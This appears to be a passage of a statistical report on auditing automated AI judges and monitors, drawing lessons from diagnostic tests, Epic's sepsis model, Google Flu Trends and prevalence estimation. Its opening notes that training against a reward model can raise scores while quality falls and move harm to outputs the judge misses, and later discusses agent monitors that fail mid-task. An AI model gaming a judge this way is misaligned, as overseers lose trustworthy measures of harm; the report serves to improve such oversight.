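Earlier research that Li reviews found stronger effects. When developers optimise a model against a fixed reward model (an automated scorer used in training), the score keeps rising but true quality eventually falls. Training a model on human feedback can also make people more likely to accept its wrong answers, so replacing the automated judge with people doesn't fully solve the problem.

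A developer who uses a judge in training therefore needs human labels on outputs from the trained model, including ones the judge passed. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether training removed the harm or only moved it to outputs where the judge doesn't detect it.

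## Failed extrapolations in medicine and disease surveillance

Automated judges of AI output are so new that few audits of them have later been checked against the truth. Medicine and public health have a longer record. In the cases below, researchers validated a measure in one setting, others relied on it in another, and someone later found out how well it worked there.

### Tests validated on the clearly ill and the clearly well

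A diagnostic test is easiest to validate on people whose condition is already known, such as patients with advanced cancer and healthy volunteers. Doctors then use the test on people with ambiguous symptoms, who may have an early cancer or another disease that resembles it. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein named this difference between the two groups as one of two main reasons why many tests had proved worthless after early promise. The other was that the people who interpreted the test and the people who made the true diagnosis had not worked independently. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, for bacterial infection.

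Researchers now call the first problem spectrum bias. Suppose a test detects 90% of advanced cancers and 40% of early ones, and gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy volunteers and 20% of people with other bowel diseases. Validating it on advanced cancers and healthy volunteers gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. In a clinic where 30% of the cancers are advanced and everyone without cancer has another bowel disease, the sensitivity is 55% and the specificity 80%, although the test's accuracy for each kind of patient is unchanged.

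If 5% of the clinic's patients have cancer, the validation figures imply that 70% of positive results are right, but only 13% are. The test flags 22% of the patients, and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the validated error rates still gives an estimate that 22% have cancer, rather than 5%.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured how much such shortcuts matter, using 184 studies of 218 tests. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, they found that studies which recruited patients and controls separately overstated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in the ill divided by the odds in the well, and a threefold difference in it reflects a smaller difference in sensitivity and specificity. A test with 90% for each has a ratio of 81, while a third of that, 27, corresponds to about 84% for each. Even this difference matters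 when a disease is rare, because a rise in the false alarm rate from 10% to 16% produces about 60% more false alarms.

The effect isn't universal. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a genetic test, then dropped the four whose control patients were not suspected of having the disease. Accuracy hardly changed. But only five studies remained, and the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

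Spectrum bias violates the assumption that a test's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the validation and in the clinic. Recording how advanced each cancer was in the validation could have exposed the lower sensitivity, since the test would have done worse on the earlier cancers. It could not have exposed the false alarms, because the validation included nobody with a similar disease. A simple check would have been to test the next few dozen patients who came in with the relevant symptoms and follow them until their diagnosis was clear. Among 40 patients without cancer, the validation results would imply about one false alarm, but in this example there would be about eight. An audit that tests an AI judge only on bomb recipes and flat refusals has the same weakness, and the same remedy applies: checking by hand the next few dozen responses the judge scores in actual use.

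Spectrum bias is still a problem even though researchers know about it. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls it a central reason that promising cancer markers perform worse than expected in screening.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chances of survival. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for more than half of US hospitals, added a model to that software that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

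In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital. The AUROC was 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, at the hospital's alert threshold. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis.

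The two sets of figures measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those used by US health authorities. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. But a model that has learned to predict which cases clinicians recognise may add little to what clinicians already know.

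Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. They took each patient's highest score over three periods. The first was the whole stay, and the second ended when the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The third also ended then, or earlier if staff had already shown that they suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

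| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of the stays involved sepsis, an alert in the last row was about as informative as picking a patient at random. The model used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent skill came from data showing that a doctor had already acted. But part of the drop occurred simply because hospitals know less about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

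The whole-stay figure of 0.87 is higher than any Epic had reported, so the choice of which scores and cases to count probably explains more of the failure than the move to a new hospital. But the hospital also mattered. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes research that found the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

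It was wrong to assume that a model that succeeded at recognising billed cases of sepsis would also warn about sepsis before anyone suspected it. Epic's developers could have checked the timing of the warnings, because they used the times of clinicians' actions to define onset. Finding the cases that clinicians missed would have required a different definition of sepsis.

A simple check was to compare the time of each first alert with the time of the first relevant order. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) did this in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, a study of 8,206 stays at five hospitals in a Colorado group. They identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, as Epic did, and found an AUROC of 0.73, which looks like a modest success. But the score reached their threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test.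 The model didn't run in emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay. Even so, timestamps already in the records strongly suggested the problem two years before the Michigan results.

A monitor for AI agents could fail in the same way. If its developers validated it on finished transcripts, in which the user may already have complained, its score would be weak evidence of whether it could stop an agent halfway through a task.

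### Epic's reply and its second model

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had used a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC.

Epic had a better point about the 183 sepsis patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. Jercich quotes the company as saying that these patients, who made up 7% of all sepsis cases, "otherwise might have been missed". To reach them, staff would have had to respond to 6,971 alerts, or about 38 for each patient. A hospital might accept that workload if each response took two minutes, but not if it took an hour.

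In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own records. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time outside researchers got similar results. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). When they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90.

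The threshold did not transfer between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the Michigan hospital needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed one of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases than expected, even with a good AUROC at both places. These four health systems had also tuned the model on their own data, so the results don't show how it performs untuned.

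The figures leave out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using their scores. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

The model's measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The second version's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. With Sepsis-3, counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, a bigger drop than Wong and colleagues found.

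### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates each week what share of visits to the doctor are for flu-like illness, but its reports appear one to two weeks late. Google tried to provide the same number within a day by counting searches. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described the method in 2009 in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took the 50 million most common US searches and tested how well each one alone tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions. They then ranked the searches and added them together one by one, stopping at 45, when the fit no longer improved.

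All 45 searches appeared to be related to flu, but many of the next 55 did not. Some of those were about high school basketball, which is played in winter. Adding the 81st search, "oscar nominations", made the fit much worse.

The final model had a single explanatory variable, the share of searches that were among the 45 queries. Ginsberg and colleagues fitted it to 1,152 data points, one for each of 128 weeks in each of the nine regions. Their validation was careful by the usual standards of machine learning, because they tested the model on 42 later weeks that they had kept out of every earlier step. The average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.97, and the lowest in any region was 0.92.

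Flu Trends then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised the model. Starting in August 2011, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013, its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

News coverage may well have contributed to the peak in early 2013 by leading healthy people to search for flu. But it is a poor explanation for two years of almost continuous error, particularly since the revised model had performed well during earlier scares. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of this effect, and *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, lists it as a cause of the overestimates, along with searches about illnesses that have similar symptoms.

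Another possible explanation for Google Flu Trends' errors is that Google changed its search engine. In June 2011 it began to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. The timing fits, and searches about treating flu or telling it from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors. But this evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 searches the model used, so outside researchers had to guess at them from related data.

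A third possible cause is the way Google chose the searches. With 50 million candidates, some would match the CDC's data only because they were also popular in winter. This could explain why the first version missed the pandemic, which began in spring, but it explains the later overestimates less well.

In each of these explanations, the model failed because a given level of searching no longer corresponded to the same level of flu. The original validation could not have shown that this would happen in 2011, but its limits in 2009 were easier to see. The CDC supplied no figures for weeks outside the flu season, so Ginsberg and colleagues had never tested the model on an off-season outbreak. They had also relied on correlation, which doesn't measure whether estimates are at the right level, and the model's later estimates were at the wrong level.

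Checking Google Flu Trends would have taken almost no effort, because the CDC published the figures it was estimating every week or two. Its errors were persistent, so last week's error helped to predict this week's. Between 2011 and 2013, a forecast based only on the CDC's older reports had an average error about a third smaller than that of Flu Trends. Combining the two and correcting for recent errors brought the average error down to roughly half that of Flu Trends. The searches therefore still contained useful information, but the model needed regular recalibration. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), who were among its main critics, wrote that its problems were not inherent to research with big data.

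### Employment tests

People can also be too cautious about extrapolation. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists believed that a test could predict job performance at one company but not at another, even for the same job, so employers had to validate each test locally. Psychologists believed this because local studies gave very different results.

In 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that small samples caused much of the apparent variation between companies in how well a hiring test predicts job performance. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.25 with job performance at every company, and each company checks it on 70 workers. By chance alone, 95% of the companies would get a correlation somewhere between 0.03 and 0.47, and nearly half would find no statistically significant correlation. Schmidt and Hunter's approach, known as validity generalisation, subtracts the variation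 that chance and other flaws in the studies would produce. For many tests, little variation was left, so a new employer could rely on studies done at other companies.

This differs from the three failures because the evidence came from many sites. Dozens of small validations can show how much a measure varies from place to place, after allowing for chance, which a single validation can't do however large it is.

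The size of the correlations turned out to be less secure. Companies know the job performance only of people they hired. If they hired those with high scores, the workers' scores are bunched together, which makes the correlation look weaker than it would be among all applicants. Analysts corrected for this "range restriction" with the formula

corrected r = r × U / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1)),

where r is the correlation among the workers and U is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among workers. If U is 1.5, a correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36.

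Analysts often didn't know U for a given study, so they borrowed typical values from other studies. But many studies had tested existing employees, whom the company had not used that test to hire. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that U is probably close to 1 in such studies and that their results need no correction. In the example, the uncorrected 0.25 would then be the right answer. The correction was itself an extrapolation from one kind of study to another, and analysts could easily have checked it by looking up whether each study had tested applicants or employees.

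Sackett and colleagues concluded that selection tests remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. The ranking of methods may also change. Cognitive ability tests were long considered the best predictor, but structured interviews may be better, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, published by SIOP, the field's professional society. Other psychologists dispute the new estimates and argue that leaving out the correction makes cognitive tests look weaker than they are.

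## Rare behaviours and the limits of small audits

An automated judge can agree closely with people on a few hundred cases and still miscount a rare behaviour. If seven users in 10,000 show the behaviour, the count depends mostly on how often the judge wrongly flags the other 9,993.

### OpenAI's estimate of psychosis and mania

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to such conversations, reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts, and used a system that flags such conversations in real traffic. Neither the post nor OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives error rates for that system.

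OpenAI calls the figures an "initial analysis" that may change materially. It warns that because these conversations are so rare, "even small differences in how we measure them" can significantly affect the results. In a footnote, it adds that the system has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

The post reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when rating whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. It gives no agreement figure for judging whether a user shows signs of psychosis or mania, which is the judgment the 0.07% depends on.

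In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Platformer multiplied the rate by 800 million weekly users to get 560,000 people, and hoped for updated data within six months to a year. OpenAI put weekly users at more than 900 million in its February 2026 post, *An update on our mental health-related work*, but did not revise the rate there or in its May 2026 post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. The May post does describe one way to undercount: in conversations about suicide or violence, a message can look ordinary until someone reads it alongside earlier ones.

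### More false flags than true ones

The error rates in this example are invented, since OpenAI's judge may be much better or worse. At a prevalence of 0.07%, 700 of a million users show signs and 999,300 do not. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags 999 people, so its false flags outnumber its correct ones even if it finds all 700 real cases. If its sensitivity is 80%, it finds 560 of them. Only 36% of its flags are then correct, and it reports a rate of 0.156%, more than twice the true one.

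This judge would do well in an ordinary audit. Given 100 users with signs and 100 without, it would typically flag 80 of the first group and none of the second, for a kappa of 0.80.

Solving the problem in reverse, with the Rogan–Gladen correction, gives the true prevalence behind a flagged share of 0.07%.

| False-positive rate | True prevalence if sensitivity is 90% | True prevalence if sensitivity is 50% |
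|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078% | 0.14% |
| 0.01% | 0.067% | 0.12% |
| 0.05% | 0.022% | 0.040% |
| 0.07% | 0 | 0 |

Among 800 million users, that is between zero and 1.1 million people. OpenAI may have corrected its figure for such errors, but doesn't mention doing so in the post.

Small changes in a judge's error rate can also distort trends. If the false-positive rate of a judge with 80% sensitivity rose from 0.01% to 0.03%, the reported rate would rise by 30% with no change in users' behaviour. An audit of 1,000 harmless cases would probably find no false alarms either before or after the increase.

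Counting flagged users instead of flagged messages raises the false-flag rate, just as repeated attempts raise the chance that a jailbreak succeeds. If a user who sends 40 messages in a week is flagged when any one of them is, independent errors at a rate of 0.002% per message would wrongly flag about 0.08% of users.

### The rule of three

When an audit finds no errors, the error rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent, randomly drawn cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

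highest plausible error rate = 3 / n,

with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, which they credit to Hanley, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their patients. It works for n above about 30.

A team needs about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms to show that a judge's false-positive rate is below 0.01%. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases. A judge with a true rate of 0.005%, half the limit, would produce no false alarms in 30,000 cases only 22% of the time.

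Audits in published research are usually far smaller. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, tested the language model Nemotron-3-Super on conversations from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The model flagged none of 696 harmless conversations and caught 101 of 202 toxic ones. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.43%. Fewer than 1% of GitHub conversations are toxic, so with a false-positive rate that high, about half of the model's flags would be wrong.

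The same rule limits what an audit of unflagged cases can establish. If people read 1,000 unflagged users' conversations and find no misses, up to 0.3% of unflagged users could still show signs. That is over four times the 0.07% that the team wants to measure. A judge that never flagged anyone would pass this audit about half the time.

### Reading the flags

Measuring false alarms takes much less work once the judge has graded real traffic, because people need to read only what it flagged. The invented judge flags 1,559 of a million users. Suppose reviewers read a random 200 of those flags and confirm 72, or 36%. The 95% interval is 30% to 43%, so between 0.046% and 0.067% of all users were flagged and do show signs. Any users the judge missed would add to that, so 0.046% is a lower bound on prevalence.

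The bound assumes the reviewers are right. If they wrongly confirmed one in ten false flags, they would count about 85 cases instead of 72. A second reader for each confirmed case would help catch these errors.

Which flags the auditors read also matters. The classifier in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorts reports of security incidents involving language models into categories. On 1,200 incidents labelled by people, its precision ranged from 93% in one category to 13% in another. Multiplying every category's count by the average precision would badly overstate the number of correct flags in the least precise categories.

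### Looking for misses

Misses are harder to find because there are so many unflagged cases. One solution is to read more of the cases that look risky, while giving every case some known chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from another model. A small constant in the formula ensures that items with very low scores can still be selected. The analysts then weight each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in a stratified audit.

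Because the score affects only which items enter the sample, a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. However, a language model supplies the labels at Pinterest, and its false positives can inflate a low rate. Dobi and colleagues have people check a random subsample. They give the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option, but the company leaves it out of the main metric and monitors the labelling model's error rates instead.

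Score-based sampling finds misses that scored just below the judge's cut-off. The invented judge missed 140 users out of a million. Suppose 100 of them are among the 10,000 users just below the cut-off, and the other 40 are among the remaining 988,000 unflagged users. Reading 2,000 unflagged users at random would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a miss. Reading 1,000 from each group would find about ten misses near the cut-off, each representing ten users, but would have only a 4% chance of finding any of the other 40.

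If the team finds no missed users in its sample of the low-scoring group, the rule of three still allows for almost 3,000 in the whole group. Adding up the limits for the flagged, borderline and low-scoring users gives a range for prevalence of about 0.05% to 0.4%. That range is wide, but reporting only the best single estimate, 0.066%, would hide how little the team knows about users whom the judge scored as plainly fine.

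A different detector might find some of the cases the first one missed, if it doesn't make the same mistakes. In the GitHub study, Rahman and colleagues first tried a second language model, with the same instructions, on 898 conversations that people had already labelled. The two models disagreed on 87 conversations, which contained only 5% of the main model's mistakes, because the second model made the other 95% too. Picking 87 conversations at random would have exposed about 10%.

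The alternative was a small program trained on human labels to predict when the main model would go wrong, using the main model's scores for features such as escalation and subtle criticism. The 80 conversations it picked out exposed 69% of the mistakes.

The team then ran the main model and this program on 124,757 new conversations. The model labelled 805 of them toxic, and the program picked out 1,874 labels for two researchers to review. They changed 169 labels, 155 from non-toxic to toxic and 14 the other way, which left 946 toxic conversations, or 0.76%. To look for remaining misses, they also read a random 4,800 of the conversations that the model had labelled non-toxic and the program had not picked out, and found that four were toxic.

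Rahman and colleagues report this as a false-negative rate of 0.083%, with an interval of 0.023% to 0.213%, but they divide by the number of conversations that passed rather than the number that were toxic. Applied to all the conversations that passed, the rate implies about 100 missed toxic conversations, compared with about 920 correctly found. The procedure therefore missed about 10% of toxic conversations, with an interval of 3% to 22%. These misses barely lower the study's estimate of overall accuracy, 99.90%, because so few conversations are toxic.

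If two detectors' misses were unrelated, the number of cases both found could also be used to estimate the total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose detector A finds 560 real cases, detector B finds 350, and 280 are the same. A found 80% of B's cases, so it presumably found 80% of all cases, which makes the total 700. But if both detectors are better at catching blunt cases, they overlap more. With 330 shared cases, the same calculation gives 594, which is too low if the true total is 700.

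A few planted cases can be enough to show that misses are common. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, tested whether ChatGPT alerts parents when a teenager seems to be in danger. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. Even if there were only 13 accounts, an alert rate above about 21% would be unlikely to produce no alerts, assuming the results were independent.

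The accounts may not have been independent, though. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so most of the tests may have ended before alerts were on. If so, this one delay explains most of the failures, and they are weak evidence about accounts linked months ago. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the tests, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still got no timely alert.

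### Existence and absence

If reviewers correctly confirm 72 cases, at least 72 exist, whatever the judge's sensitivity and however the team chose what to read. In the example with two detectors, the 580 different cases they found exist even though the estimated total is wrong. To turn such a count into a share of all users, the team needs to read either every flag or a random sample of them, but it still doesn't need to assume anything about misses.

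Claims of absence depend on sensitivity. If a judge flags nothing in n randomly drawn transcripts, the rule of three becomes

highest plausible rate = 3 / (n × sensitivity).

When a judge flags none of 100,000 transcripts, the upper limit on the behaviour's rate is about 0.004% if the judge catches 80% of cases, but 0.06% if it catches 5%. This catch rate, the judge's sensitivity, has to be for the behaviour in question as it occurs in those transcripts. Where nobody has confirmed a natural case, a team can measure sensitivity only on planted cases. If the real behaviour is subtler than the planted cases, 100,000 transcripts without a flag may establish almost nothing.

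## Estimating an overall rate from a random audit

If auditors draw their cases at random from the target population, they can correct a judge's estimate of the overall rate of harm, however biased the judge is. This works even if the judge's mistakes cluster in one language or writing style without anyone knowing. Random sampling removes the need for the transport assumptions that other audits depend on.

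### How the correction works

For any single output, the residual is the human label minus the judge's verdict, so the label equals the verdict plus the residual. Averaging over the whole target gives

true rate = average verdict + average residual.

The judge has graded every output, so the team knows the average verdict exactly. It doesn't know the average residual, because people have labelled only the audit. But the average of a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the population's average, which means that its errors would cancel out over many repeated draws. The team can therefore use the difference estimator:

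estimated rate = average verdict over all outputs + average residual in the audit.

The derivation doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, so the estimate would be unbiased even if the judge's verdicts were random, though it would be less precise.

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 100,000 outputs, and people label a random 400 of them.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: harmful | 32 | 4 | 36 |
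| Human label: harmless | 16 | 348 | 364 |
| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

The 4 misses and 16 false alarms give an average residual of (4 − 16)/400, or −3 percentage points, so the estimated rate is 12% − 3%, or 9%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the residuals / number of labels).

The variance is 20/400 − 0.03², or 0.0491, and the margin is 2.2 points. Without the judge, the team would also estimate 9%, from 36 harmful outputs in 400. But the variance of the labels is 0.09 × 0.91, or 0.0819, which gives a margin of 2.8 points. The team would need about 667 labels to reach 2.2 points without the judge, about 267 more than with it.

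The judge helps by correcting for some of the chance variation in which outputs the audit includes. Suppose the audit had included 56 flagged outputs instead of 48, and the eight extra ones were all harmful. The labels alone would then give a rate of 44 of 400, or 11%. But the judge flagged 14% of the audit and only 12% of the target, so the audit included too many flagged outputs. The difference estimator subtracts those two percentage points and gives 9% again.

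The guarantee fails if the team adjusts the judge to fit the audit. Rewriting the judge's instructions until it agrees with the 400 labels would shrink the residuals in the audit but not necessarily anywhere else. The guarantee also fails if people skip some of the outputs they drew. If they skipped 40 of the 400 because the transcripts were too long, the estimate could vary by ten percentage points depending on what those 40 contained.

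Auditors can give some outputs a higher chance of selection than others, as long as they know each output's chance. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a version of the estimator for opinion surveys that weights each residual by the number of cases it represents, as in the earlier audit of 100 flagged and 100 passed transcripts.

### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

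Survey statisticians used this estimator long before anyone applied it to AI. They often have an easily obtained but inaccurate figure for every household or firm, such as one from an old tax record, and an accurate answer from only a sample. *Model Assisted Survey Sampling*, by Särndal, Swensson and Wretman (1992), is a standard textbook on combining the two.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, applied the idea to machine-learning predictions and extended it from averages to medians and regression coefficients. They note that their estimator of an average is the difference estimator. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, matches the vocabulary of the two fields term by term and shows that the formulas are identical. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the fields differ mainly in emphasis, since survey statisticians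 mostly estimate averages and totals.

The two fields also explain the randomness differently. In survey sampling, it comes from the auditors' random selection of outputs to check, and the target is a fixed list, such as the 100,000 outputs. Prediction-powered inference usually treats those outputs as draws from a larger population, such as everything the model might write for the same users. That supports a broader claim, but only if the 100,000 outputs are a random sample of that population. The margin of error then has to allow for chance variation among them, which in the example raises it only from 2.17 to 2.18 points.

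Chen and colleagues place design-based supervised learning in the same family. Egami and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 for social scientists who use language models to label texts. It gives every output a pseudo-label, which is the judge's verdict plus, for audited outputs, the residual divided by the chance of being audited. That chance is 0.004 in the example, so each audited miss gets a pseudo-label of 250 and each audited false alarm gets −249. Pseudo-labels can't be interpreted individually, but their average over all 100,000 outputs is 9%. Researchers can also use them in a regression, for instance to test whether harm is more common in long conversations.

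### How many labels a judge can save

The plain difference estimator takes each verdict at face value, although only two-thirds of the flags in the example are right. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a tuning parameter, λ, which sets how much weight the verdicts get:

estimate = harmful share of the audit + λ × (flagged share of the target − flagged share of the audit).

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and is the plain difference estimator when λ is 1. When the judge has graded far more outputs than people have labelled, the best λ is the covariance of labels and verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts, this equals the harmful share of flagged outputs minus the harmful share of passed ones. In the example it is 32/48 − 4/352, or 0.66. Each flagged output in the audit beyond the expected number therefore raises the count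 of harmful outputs by about 0.66 on average, and the estimator with this λ subtracts that amount.

With the best λ, the variance is

variance from the labels alone × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. In the example ρ² is 0.55, so the margin falls to 1.9 points, and the 400 labels are worth about 896. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation*, express the same rule as a saving: the share of labels that a team can do without is about ρ². To compare two systems on the same inputs, they use the correlation between differences in the human scores and differences in the automatic ones. Because the correlation is squared, even a metric that tends to rank outputs backwards can save labels.

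A judge's rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to how many human labels it saves. The judge in the opening example agreed with the human labels on 92% of cases, but its ρ² is only 0.23. The HarmBench classifier in Wan and colleagues' study was right on 97% of outputs, and its ρ² works out to 0.44. Using it would have reduced the number of labels a team needed by nearly half, even though it missed 21 of the 48 harmful outputs.

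Tuning λ matters most when harm is rare. The plain difference estimator is less precise than the labels alone whenever the best λ is below one half, which is usual when most flags are false alarms. For example, the previous section's invented judge of psychosis and mania is right on only 36% of its flags, and its best λ is also about 0.36. Using the plain difference estimator with this judge would increase the variance by more than 60% compared with using the labels alone.

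A random audit of 400 would be of little use there even with tuning. It would have a 63% chance of containing none of the judge's errors. All the residuals would then be zero, and the formula would give the judge's raw rate, which is more than twice the true rate, with almost no margin of error. The correction would still be unbiased over many repeated audits, but most of them would leave the judge's rate unchanged.

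In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that the tuned estimator from *PPI++* can do worse than the labels alone when the audit is small, because the team has to estimate λ from the same few labels. The *PPI++* description of the estimator as "never worse than classical inference", which uses only the labels, therefore holds only for large audits. For normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.05 for 400 labels and 0.24 for 20.

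Tuning λ with a useless judge adds little variance. Mani and colleagues calculate that if a team estimates λ on each half of the labels and applies it to the other half, a judge unrelated to the truth increases the variance by 2/(n − 2), which is 11% for 20 labels and 0.5% for 400. Using all the labels for both steps causes a worse problem, because the usual interval is then always narrower than the one from labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise. In a test on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

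### Why the savings have a ceiling

Running the judge on more outputs doesn't remove the need for labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that for yes-or-no verdicts and a random audit, no unbiased estimator that uses only the labels and verdicts can beat the tuned estimator. A judge can at most make the labels as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels used alone, however many outputs it grades.

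They then asked how large ρ² can be when the judge is no better at its task than the evaluated model is at its own. If the judge agrees with the truth on no more of the outputs than the model gets right, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

In a safety evaluation, the model's score is the share of its outputs that are safe. Suppose 90 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and the judge makes 90 errors. The judge is most useful if all its errors are false alarms, so that it flags the 90 harmful outputs and 90 safe ones. Every output it passes is then safe, and the only uncertainty is about the 180 it flags, half of which are harmful. More than half of the original uncertainty still remains, so the judge multiplies the value of the labels by only 1.82. This factor approaches a limit of 2 as harm becomes rarer.

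A judge that passed everything would also make 90 errors here, so the ceiling applies to any judge that is no more accurate than one that never flags anything. When only 0.07% of cases are harmful, a judge has to be right more than 99.93% of the time to avoid this ceiling. The judge in the worked example is accurate enough, making 20 errors where one that passed everything would make 36. More generally, if a judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the model, the ceiling is 2/ε, so a judge that made a tenth as many errors could in principle make each label worth twenty.

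Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. The savings factor stayed below two except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often well below two. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the savings, but the factor still stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. In the earlier applications they review, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

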